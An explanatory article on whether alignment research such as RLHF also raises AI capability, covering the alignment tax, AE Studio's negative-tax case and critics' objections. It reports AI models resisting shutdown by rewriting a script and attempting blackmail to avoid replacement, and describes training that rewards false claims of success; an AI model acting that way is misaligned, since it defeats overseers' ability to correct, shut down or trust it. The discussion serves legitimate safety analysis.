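# Claims that alignment research pays for itself in capability

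## Alignment, human feedback training and the alignment tax

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers usually distinguish it from work on capability, meaning what a system can do, which they measure with tests in areas such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. Many people in the field long expected that a developer who worked on alignment would finish later, or with a weaker product, than a rival who did not. Some advocates of AI safety now claim that alignment research makes systems more useful as well as safer, enough to make up for the effort it takes. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that safety-minded researchers developed and OpenAI used to build ChatGPT.

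The claim is hard to assess partly because "alignment" has several meanings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on applying the method to a commercial language model, uses the word to mean that a model acts as its user intends, including implicit intentions such as staying truthful and doing no harm. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, calls a system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A more helpful system is more useful, so alignment and capability overlap under either definition. But Askell and colleagues also noted that some of the researchers most worried about alignment expect it to become a different kind of problem once systems are extremely capable. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing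 Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three concepts of alignment and argues that a measure that promotes one can be counterproductive for another.

### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model. Its developer trains it to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Given a prompt, the base model produces text that would plausibly follow, whether or not that helps the user.

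OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) illustrates how a base model differs from an assistant. The post presented InstructGPT, a version of the base model GPT-3 trained with RLHF. OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth for everyone to see.

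GPT-3's response was reasonable by the standard of its training. On a web page, a line like that prompt could well come from a list of exercises, so more exercises are a fair guess at what comes next. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave roughly this explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying the model was guessing at a pattern as if the prompt were text on a random web page.

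Users could often get GPT-3 to do a task by writing the prompt carefully, for instance by putting a few worked examples before the question. OpenAI described RLHF as "unlocking" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. It argued that the extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training, too little to teach the model much that was new. If that is right, people can reasonably disagree about whether InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3 or only easier to use.

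### The three steps of RLHF

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, some written by the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Writing answers is slow, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. So in the second step the contractors only compared. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. From these pairs the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

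loss = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Applied to the difference between two answers' rewards, it gives the predicted probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a contractor will choose A is 73%. If the contractor chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the contractor chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training will narrow or reverse the gap. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the gap. Chess ratings also use the difference in points to estimate who will win.

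The reward measures human preferences only roughly. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and when Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices, the models correctly predicted other contractors' choices about 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues said that the method aligns a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

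The third step is the reinforcement learning. The model from step one receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to look at these answers, so this step can run on prompts without any human labels. The objective to maximise is

expected reward − β × KL( trained model ‖ starting model )

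The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model that step one produced. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over answers the trained model writes, of the logarithm of a ratio: the probability the trained model gives the answer divided by the probability the starting model gave it. An answer that has become ten times as likely has a log ratio of about 2.3, which subtracts 2.3β from its reward. Without the penalty, training could settle on answers that score well by exploiting errors in the reward model, although people would dislike them. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model.

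These formulas contain no term for safety. What the model learns depends on what the developer asks the contractors to prefer. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same procedure can produce an assistant that refuses dangerous requests or a helpful-only model, which is trained to be useful but not taught to refuse them.

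### Who developed it, and why

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The first author, Paul Christiano, later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to the interview podcast AXRP (2021).

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula will capture the goal only approximately, so the robot may score well without doing what anyone wanted. The paper's solution was to have people watch pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot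 a backflip.

On the paper's first page, Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for the work. They worried that powerful systems would pursue objectives at odds with human values, and they thought that removing the need for a written reward function would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". People now argue over this double motive, but it was there from the start, and they did not treat it as a problem. They cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings, and saw their contribution as making it work with modern neural networks and much harder tasks.

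Between 2019 and 2021 researchers, several of them at OpenAI, applied the method to language, mainly to summarising text. Groups outside safety research had meanwhile used human feedback as a reward in dialogue and translation. In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers and called this the first time its alignment research had gone into its product.

### The alignment tax

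The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *alignment tax* defines the term as the extra cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The idea is older than its use for language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) does not use the word "tax", but it compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas about capability and similar computing resources. One hurries to build an advanced AI but takes enough care to have a better than 25% chance of aligning it. The other cuts every corner to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, held that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He argued mostly from engineering analogies, such as the extra testing needed for a space probe that nobody can repair after launch.

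The entry also credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses to the tax in an April 2020 talk. People can find ways to pay it, by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, or reduce it, by making the methods developers already use easier to align.

Language model researchers gave the term a narrower meaning. Askell and colleagues used it for a possible loss of performance, in which aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". They tested for this by running the same evaluations with and without a prompt that showed a polite and accurate assistant at work. On coding tests the prompt hurt their small models and helped their largest ones, so they titled the passage "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". Ouyang and colleagues used the term for lower scores on some academic language tests after RLHF, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) still uses it for lost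 performance, in its case on multi-turn conversation. Yudkowsky had meant something very different, the extra time needed to build a safe superhuman system. If a chatbot gains a few points on a coding test after alignment training, that is weak evidence about whether such a system would take 50% longer to build.

The size of the tax matters because, as OpenAI reasoned, developers are less likely to adopt alignment if it makes a model worse at things customers want. In the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, markovial and Dakara describe a scale from "Max Tax", where aligning a system destroys all of its performance, to "No Tax", where the system loses no performance and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. A negative tax lies beyond the "No Tax" end of that scale and means that aligning the system makes it more capable.

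Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) defines an alignment tax broadly, as any additional cost that a developer incurs in aligning a system, and divides it into performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes.

A performance tax is a regression "compared to an unaligned baseline". If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability, the tax is how far the aligned model falls below Z. Leike also proposes measuring it as the extra computation the aligned model needs at the time of use to get back to Z. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that writes four answers on a tenth of all tasks, but by his definition it should be 30%, since the unaligned model would have written one of the four anyway.) The tax is negative if the aligned model scores above Z or reaches Z with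 less computation, which Leike reports sometimes happens on standard benchmarks. He adds that the tax on "usability", which benchmarks capture poorly, has been significantly negative for most uses, because a base model is not trained to help users. That judgement leaves out content restrictions, which may add a further tax when a model refuses legitimate requests.

Development taxes are the effort and money that go into alignment, including researchers' time, computation and pay for the people who give feedback. Leike's "pretty rough" guess for InstructGPT is 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. This expense cannot fall below zero, so anyone who calls the tax negative must be counting savings that alignment brings elsewhere, for example if a small aligned model does a job that would otherwise need a much larger and more expensive one.

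The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. This took about nine months for GPT-3. By late 2022 Leike thought three months was enough for a pretty good model, though he warned that the techniques of the time would at some point stop working on more capable systems. Elapsed time can't be negative, so a negative tax would have to mean that the aligned model reached customers sooner than an unaligned one could have. This is conceivable if customers would not accept the unaligned model until its developer had spent even longer making it usable.

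All three depend on the choice of baseline. An assistant trained with RLHF can appear to have a large negative alignment tax, meaning a capability gain, when compared with a raw base model. Much of that gain may disappear when the assistant is compared with a helpful-only model that had the same amount of training, because the helpful-only model also follows instructions and never refuses a request.

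Advocates hold that alignment research has already produced negative alignment taxes, making models more capable as well as better aligned, and that researchers should look for more because companies will adopt such work voluntarily. Critics answer that alignment work that improves capability is product development, and that it speeds up AI while drawing effort away from safety work that has no commercial demand. Some people take a middle position, defending the research behind RLHF but rejecting the general claim that alignment research improves capability.

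## The case that alignment research makes AI more capable

AE Studio, a software consultancy that spends its profits on research, has argued for this view repeatedly since 2024. AE Studio first put the money into brain-computer interfaces, which it hoped would help people solve problems such as alignment, and it changed its plans as it came to expect advanced AI sooner. On its website AE Studio says that it gives priority to methods that improve alignment and capability together. It set out its reasons in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) and later adapted them for politicians and newspaper readers. In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

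1. RLHF began as safety work.
2. It made language models far more useful.
3. Every leading developer adopted it, because a company that did without it would have lost to its rivals.
4. Researchers can find more techniques that make models both safer and more capable.
5. So money spent on alignment research also buys progress in AI, and people who want progress have their own reasons to pay for it.

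The claim about RLHF's origins is fair but incomplete, since safety was only one of Christiano and colleagues' two reasons for the work. To show that RLHF made models useful, AE Studio compared GPT-4 with its base model and called the finished version far more useful and far more aligned, the opposite of what believers in an alignment tax would have predicted. It also quoted Anthropic researchers, who had reported in 2022 that alignment training improved their large models, although models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some capability. But a raw base model is the easiest baseline to beat, and whether ChatGPT owed its success to RLHF is a separate question.

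Companies that care little about AI risk use RLHF, which is good evidence that RLHF improves capability. It is weaker evidence that making models safer does, because the developer decides what the human raters should reward. One commenter on the essay doubted that a developer would lose any capability by telling its raters to ignore harmlessness and prefer the most helpful response, and expected a gain if anything. AE Studio replied that some techniques can serve either alignment or capability, depending on how a developer uses them, while others inherently improve both, and said RLHF was probably the best example of the second kind. That classification seems wrong, since the same procedure can produce a model trained only to be helpful.

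### The attractor argument

AE Studio wanted the alignment tax to fall below zero, whereas most people who worry about the tax would be content with zero. Its reason was a claim about incentives. It wrote of a "trillion dollar attractor state" that draws the industry towards ever more powerful AI, an attractor being a state that a system ends up in from many different starting points. It thought that no realistic plan could ignore this pull, and that ignoring the danger to humanity "could be collectively suicidal". Safety would therefore have to come as part of whatever made systems more capable.

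Suppose researchers invent three techniques that make a model equally safe. Technique A makes the model 5% worse at its job, B doesn't change its performance, and C makes it 5% better. A developer in a close race will probably refuse to use A. It has no strong reason to refuse B, but no commercial reason to adopt it. It will adopt C even if nobody in the company has thought about AI risk, and its rivals will then have to do the same. AE Studio concluded that a technique like C would probably be better than one like B. The best case it could imagine was a technique that was guaranteed to remove existential risk and improved performance so much that nobody could compete without it in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

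This is a good argument about adoption, but one condition is that developers can't get the extra 5% more cheaply in some other way, such as a larger model or better data. Another commenter argued roughly that if a lab knows a more cost-effective way to raise capability, spending the money on alignment is still a tax. AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques might turn out to be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. RLHF may well have been one in 2022, but it is uncertain whether techniques that nobody has discovered yet will be.

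The argument also assumes that technique C will not bring dangerous systems much closer. If the industry would reach them at about the same time without C, the extra capability does little harm, but if C speeds things up, researchers have less time to work on the problems it does not solve. When AE Studio returned to the subject in *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), a commenter agreed that the case for advancing alignment would hold if nothing people do affected how soon powerful AI arrives, but rejected that assumption.

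AE Studio compared its proposal to differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. The comparison only partly works, because Bostrom's advice depends on being able to speed up one technology without the other, and a technique with a negative alignment tax speeds up both the protection and the AI capabilities that people need protection from.

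### The search for more techniques like RLHF

The argument depends heavily on the claim that researchers can find more techniques of this kind, since one success does not establish a pattern. AE Studio offered two main candidates. One was process supervision, which rewards a model for each good step in its reasoning instead of only for a correct final answer. This should help the model get more answers right and make it harder for it to reach them by a route that nobody would approve of. AE Studio's main evidence was OpenAI's then-new o1 model, which did four times better on a difficult test of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. But OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it had used process supervision to train o1, so the example does not show why the model improved in both respects.

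AE Studio was more excited about the other candidate, which is much more speculative. The company suspects that human brains run "prosocial algorithms" and that an AI system with something similar would automatically take other agents' interests into account. Its examples are theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want), empathy and "self-other overlap", in which a system represents others much as it represents itself. If people prefer to work with AI they can trust, and if cooperation requires understanding what others want, such algorithms could make a system both safer and more competent.

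A commenter objected that a very capable agent must do somewhat worse at its own goal if it also serves other goals. Let U measure how well an outcome serves an agent's own goal, and V how well it serves everyone else's. An agent that chooses the outcome with the highest U gets, by definition, at least as much U as an agent that chooses the outcome with the highest U + V. AE Studio replied that engineers should make other agents' interests part of the system's own goal from the start. The agent would then not experience alignment as an outside constraint, and social understanding might make it better at many tasks. But a developer who wants only U would still do better, in the limit, with an equally skilled agent that wanted only U.

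### What AE Studio concedes

AE Studio attached serious caveats to its 2024 essay. It wrote that RLHF "probably won't scale", meaning that the method will probably fail on much more capable systems. It called safetywashing, the presentation of capability gains as safety gains, a real and continuing concern, and said it would be unwise to press ahead with capability work until robust techniques with a negative tax existed. It described the whole idea as "fairly speculative and optimistic". It also accepted that developers of a system with a negative tax would still have to choose between slightly more performance and slightly more safety, but hoped they would have better options.

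In the comments, a reader pointed out that alignment work could make AI more useful on average even if a dangerous transformative system remained easier to build than a friendly one. AE Studio conceded that improving capability through alignment research does not necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. Alignment could therefore have a negative tax for chatbots and a large positive tax for superintelligence, which is the tax that worried Yudkowsky.

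### The survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio had begun thinking about the question partly because of its own survey. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, reported answers from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom they had recruited through a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field discusses its work. AE Studio offered to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible respondent. (The later essay calls the sample "grant-funded", but it included people from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.)

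The respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". About 65% disagreed that "advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals". When AE Studio asked them to predict the views of the community as a whole, they expected much more hostility to capability work than the survey found.

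As one commenter complained, both statements are worded so strongly that a researcher who disagrees with them commits to very little. "Some probability" includes one chance in a million, and goals are "mutually exclusive" only if nobody can pursue both. A researcher who would abandon any project with a 10% chance of speeding up AI could disagree with both statements without contradiction.

Berg and colleagues' explanation at the time is a bigger problem for the advocates. They thought the respondents saw capability research moving so fast that alignment research was unlikely to speed it up much. They also reported that roughly two-thirds of alignment researchers seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. If their explanation is right, the survey does not support the claim that alignment research drives progress in capability, because people who think their work barely affects capability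 will naturally say the two are compatible and see little reason to stop.

### Clean energy and fighter jets

Around the time Donald Trump returned to office, AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, made this argument in a commentary that the Las Vegas Review-Journal published as *How Trump can make AI safe*. He called for a Manhattan Project for alignment and claimed that the best alignment research increasingly seemed to improve capability "precisely because" it made systems safer and more reliable.

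In February 2025 the company published two versions of an essay, the clean-energy essay and Rosenblatt's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (2025). Their openings are almost word for word the same. Politicians had begun to take advanced AI seriously after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and American companies announced Stargate, a $500 billion computing project. But many were wary of anything called safety, and Vice President JD Vance had just used a summit in Paris to shift the discussion from "AI safety" to "AI opportunity". In response, both versions argue that alignment research probably helps a model stay competitive, but their arguments differ after that.

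| | Clean-energy version | F-16 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 22 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Main analogy | Solar and wind power | The F-16 fighter |
| Example of falling costs | Solar power, from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30 | Precision guidance, from million-dollar prototypes to affordable parts |
| Model for government incentives | Guaranteed prices for solar power | Defence contracts that reward cybersecurity |
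| Term for politicians on the right | "right-leaning policymakers" | "us conservatives" |
| Warning that such methods are unlikely to suffice for superintelligence | In a footnote | Absent |

The clean-energy version appeared on LessWrong, where it suited the readers' politics. In AE Studio's survey, about 55% of alignment researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. Such readers see renewable energy as a good cause that succeeded. For decades many people dismissed it as a luxury. Then public research, subsidies and mass production made it cheaper than fossil fuels in many places, and buyers with no interest in the climate switched to it. AE Studio's example was Georgetown, Texas, a traditionally conservative city that moved to renewable power in 2015 for its lower, more stable costs. The analogy encourages people who already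 care about alignment to make it cheap and attractive to developers instead of appealing to their consciences.

A conservative reader might take the same story as an advertisement for green subsidies. The version on AE Studio's website replaces it with the story of the "Fighter Mafia", a group that wanted a light, agile fighter when military leaders favoured heavier, more heavily armed aircraft. According to Rosenblatt, the leaders thought the idea naive until the F-16 outperformed its heavier counterparts, and air forces around the world then bought it for its performance without needing to share the group's theories. This example associates alignment with military strength and good engineering rather than with regulation.

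The two analogies support different claims. Solar power was expensive for a long time, so it illustrates a high tax that falls with investment. The F-16 is closer to a negative tax, since accepting a limit on weight produced a better aircraft. But the Fighter Mafia wanted a light aircraft because they expected it to fight better, not as a safety measure, so its success is little evidence that measures chosen for safety also improve performance. The solar analogy fails because a solar panel that replaces coal power cuts emissions whatever its owner's motives, while a developer who adopts RLHF for commercial reasons can keep the instruction-following and leave out the refusals.

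Apart from the examples of existing incentives, the policy proposals are the same in both versions:

- The government should offer computing credits, grants or preference in contracts to companies that use the best alignment methods or openly test new ones, without penalising companies that do not.
- Companies and researchers should put AI agents to work on alignment research in large numbers, which AE Studio thought worthwhile even if only about 1% of the output was remotely useful.
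- Computing centres on federal land, or built with federal money, should have to reserve a share of their capacity for "capability-friendly alignment R&D".

AE Studio also asked for government programmes modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund risky, neglected ideas. It listed ten recent papers as evidence that alignment techniques can improve performance. AE Studio has an interest in the outcome, and by 2026 it was displaying badges on its website showing that two Pentagon agencies and an intelligence research agency had judged it "awardable".

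A commenter on the clean-energy version asked whether the government could stop AI companies from collecting such subsidies for capability work that they had relabelled as safety work. The proposals make this harder than it would usually be. If officials accept better performance as a sign of good alignment research, almost any improvement to a model could qualify. The condition that research on federal computers be "capability-friendly" would also shut out work that makes a model safer by limiting what it does. (Whether research that pays for itself needs a subsidy at all is a separate problem.)

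The proposal to automate alignment research has held up best. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that AI agents had found ways to reduce alignment failures, including deception, while preserving the models' capability. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. These results support AE Studio's hopes for automation, but they are not evidence for a negative tax, because a method that preserves capability has a performance tax of about zero.

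### The Wall Street Journal op-ed

The argument reached its largest audience on 1 June 2025, when the Wall Street Journal published Rosenblatt's *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*. He began with two experiments. In one, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a script that would shut it down, and o3 rewrote the script in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still disobeyed 7% of the time. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 read fictitious emails suggesting that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him in 84% of tests.

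Rosenblatt argued in the op-ed that the work needed to keep AI aligned "also unlocks its commercial power". He wrote that using AI before RLHF was like hiring a genius who ignores requests. He said RLHF made the same underlying model useful, which led to ChatGPT and "increased the value of AI by trillions of dollars", and that later alignment methods had continued to make models faster, smarter and cheaper. He also warned that China had set up an $8.2 billion fund for research on controlling AI, and urged Washington and private companies to race to fund alignment research.

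Rosenblatt called control of AI an unsolved problem, but he left out the 2024 caveats that RLHF would probably fail on more capable systems and that companies might present capability gains as safety gains. The figure of trillions also overstates RLHF's contribution, because part of that value came from the underlying models and everything else that went into the products.

The two halves of the op-ed are also in tension. The models that resisted shutdown and attempted blackmail came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and AE Studio itself says that practically all leading developers use RLHF or a close relative of it. So the technique that Rosenblatt credited with trillions of dollars had not prevented the behaviour that made his warning urgent. He could fairly answer that this is why better techniques are needed, but then the commercial success of RLHF is no guide to whether the next profitable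 technique will make powerful systems safer.

### What company leaders say

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar claim in March 2023. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he told Fridman that "better alignment techniques lead to better capabilities and vice versa". He named RLHF and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as work that sounds like alignment but also helps make models more capable. He allowed that there were important exceptions. He also said that RLHF was maybe "not even mostly" an alignment technique, and that nobody had yet discovered how to align a super powerful system. He attributed ChatGPT's importance to its usability, which he said came from the interface as well as RLHF.

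Altman's "vice versa" is a problem for AE Studio. If capability research improves alignment as readily as alignment research improves capability, a government that wants both has no special reason to fund alignment. In February 2025 AE Studio acknowledged that capability research sometimes helps alignment, but called this route "unreliable and indirect". The case for funding alignment in particular depends on that judgment, which AE Studio presented as its own view and without evidence. *What just happened?* (2026) gives a much less innocent account of the blurred boundary Altman described, arguing that people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted the concept of alignment research towards boosting capability.

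Anthropic's more recent version of the argument is about customers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reported for Fortune that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win over big businesses. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Amodei, a co-founder, as saying that "no one" asks for a less safe product. This claim differs from AE Studio's because a bank might pay more for a model that leaks less data, even if the model is no better at mathematics or coding. Safety can therefore be profitable even if it makes the model perform worse, as long as customers value the safety more than the performance they give up.

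In February 2026, her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff we do" (Fortune, 2026). He added that he thought Anthropic did more of it than other companies, so the remark was partly a boast. Even so, if all of Anthropic's safety work paid for itself, it would relieve the commercial pressure instead of adding to it. The siblings' statements are compatible if some safety work attracts customers and some costs more than it brings in. AE Studio allowed for this in both versions of its February 2025 essay, writing that nobody claims every alignment technique will have a negative tax.

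## The case that the commercial payoff works against safety

Critics accept much of the advocates' evidence. They agree that RLHF made language models more valuable, and several of them object to it partly for that reason. They have three main arguments, which people often run together:

- **Spillover:** more valuable AI attracts money and competitors before anyone has solved the hard safety problems.
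- **Redirection:** if people praise safety research for improving products, researchers will work on the faults that customers notice and neglect the rest.
- **Concealment:** RLHF removes the faults that people can see, so models look safer than they are.

### Spillover

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued with Christiano about RLHF soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Habryka said he had been telling colleagues for two years that the method was "pushing on commercialization bottlenecks". A company with a very capable model can still be unable to sell it as a chatbot, because a few offensive answers would embarrass the company. Habryka thought this had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, and that RLHF gave developers better control over answers than the alternatives. In his account, RLHF made ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT's success started a race between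 Microsoft and Google. He guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought RLHF had mattered much less.

Habryka also cared about who was racing, because he considered Microsoft and Google much less careful than the labs that had led the field until then. He expected governments to find AI harder to regulate once both companies had committed themselves to it. Another participant replied that regulation might instead become easier, because very large companies often welcome rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't, and a run of startling products might turn the public towards regulation.

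Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano once doubted RLHF would matter so much commercially, because companies focused on capability would already have been working on it. If ChatGPT did owe much of its success to RLHF, this kind of reassurance is unreliable, since a method can be valuable before companies notice it.

*A note about differential technological development* gives a reason to think that extra investment can't speed up safety research as much as it speeds up capabilities. Many people can do parallel work at the same time, but in serial work each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose the serial part of alignment will take ten more years and dangerous AI is twelve years away. A project that completes a lot of parallel work but brings dangerous AI forward by three years leaves only nine years for the serial work. The note argues that serial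 work is the bottleneck, and that many people at AI companies who justify capability work by its benefits for alignment are doing more harm than good. The harm would be smaller if the hard problems could mostly be solved in parallel, or if researchers could make little progress on them until they had more advanced systems to study.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute makes a version of the spillover argument that would hold even if researchers solved alignment. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means systems that outperform people at almost any intellectual task. Nielsen thinks the power ASI gives to whoever uses it is a more basic problem than loss of control, which is what most writers on its dangers worry about. His reason is that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill most of humanity. An ASI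 might find such a recipe quickly, and it would then matter little whether a person or a machine used it.

Nielsen gives the example of a doomsday cultist who asks an AI for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. An aligned system will refuse. But Nielsen expects armies, open-source developers and others to build systems with weaker limits, using variants of the techniques companies developed to make their products behave. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars on further training to make an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent. Aligning one company's system therefore gives little protection against everyone else's. Alignment also makes AI acceptable to customers, governments and the press, which brings in the money to build more powerful systems. Nielsen believes that many people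 working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, objected that if one superintelligence ends up in control of the world, then alignment is what matters. Nielsen replied that plenty of people will always work on alignment, and that their work has probably brought such a system closer, although it may also have made it less likely that a single system will take control. Another reader suggested aligning an ASI to a rule against developing dangerous technology. That would work if nobody could build an ASI without the rule, which Nielsen doubts. So his argument depends on two uncertain claims, that a recipe for ruin exists and that institutions won't adapt fast enough to stop people using it. He concedes that nobody can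 prove the first claim, and that he and an acquaintance he greatly respects have opposite intuitions about it.

The spillover argument also applies much more to some alignment work than to the rest. Training a model to follow instructions makes it worth buying, while training it to refuse questions about pathogens probably adds less to its value. A company may still need some refusal training before it can release the model.

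### Redirection

Someone can reject the spillover argument and still think that commercial success has distorted safety research. Jessica Dai comes close to this position in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, where she complains that financial incentives often turn alignment research into "product development in disguise". She is sceptical of talk about AI causing extinction, which she thinks also advertises AI as capable enough to make important decisions. She is more concerned about people handing such decisions to algorithms, as they already do in criminal justice and healthcare.

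Dai's main evidence is how well the methods suit the market. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on people's comparisons between answers, and Anthropic trained Claude on comparisons made by another AI model. Dai compares this to the focus groups companies have long used to design products. In her view, it is easier to choose values that make a product generally useful than values that would prevent a catastrophe, and easier to roughly average people's opinions than to deal with serious disagreement. The result may be a chatbot that only sounds good. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe an Asian female student whose name began with M, both invented a shy, studious young woman called Mei.

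Dai doesn't ask the companies to stop, and she accepts that their methods may help with some concrete harms. But she finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main lines of alignment research are so good for building products. One fairly innocent explanation is that researchers tried many things and companies adopted the ones that sold. This still supports her worry, because companies would then be selecting alignment techniques for their value to customers, and customers can value a technique that does nothing to prevent long-term harm.

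*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and others, describes how developers can narrow the meaning of alignment. They first reduce human values to the preferences of people or AI models, and then to preferences about business tasks, such as completing code, summarising documents and editing copy, which leaves only "business alignment". Ren and colleagues list this among "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against alignment research, so they were not simply endorsing it. They wanted researchers to rely on measurement instead, though their own measurements partly supported the worry by showing that common alignment tests largely track capability.

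The redirection of safety research toward commercially useful problems matters most to people deciding what to fund or work on. Customers quickly notice if an assistant misreads their spreadsheets, but not if it would sabotage its developer in a rare situation that hasn't happened yet. The company already has a strong commercial reason to fix the spreadsheet problem, so a charity that pays for the same work may change very little.

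Nielsen calls work like this "market-supplied safety" and thinks that it almost never makes sense for one more person to do it. He would rather see people work on governance, on a pause or slowdown, or on defences outside the AI companies. He also thinks that as the companies grow, their kind of safety work dominates the field and people mistake its size for importance. In the *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a junior alignment researcher gives a personal example, having thought RLHF was a fairly good solution to part of the alignment problem before coming to believe that it "distracts people from the core issues".

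Nielsen and Dai show that commercial work gets a larger share of the effort, but the amount of other work can still grow. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers, and 40% of them, or 20 people, work on problems that customers don't care about. If commercial success lets the company employ 100 safety researchers and the share falls to 25%, then 25 people work on those problems. AE Studio could reasonably hope for this outcome. The shift toward commercial work does harm if the new money draws people away from unprofitable problems, or if funders see a large field and conclude that somebody must be working on the unprofitable ones.

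### Concealment

John Wentworth set out the concealment argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), before ChatGPT existed. He compared RLHF to the strategy of a software executive whose developers learn to keep error messages off the dashboard. They can do this by fixing the software, or by removing the messages and letting it fail silently. In the second case, the dashboard improves but customers still have the same problems. Engineers normally improve a product by finding and correcting its failures, which they can't do when the failures are hidden.

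RLHF creates a similar incentive because the reward model learns only from what the raters notice. Suppose a model has written a long program but has not finished testing it. A rater who can't check the program may well prefer an answer that claims everything works to one that admits the testing is unfinished, and training will then make false claims of success more likely. *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a satirical story on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has a cruder version in which a scholar hits his captive with a club for revealing a dangerous wish, then announces that he has trained the man not to want it.

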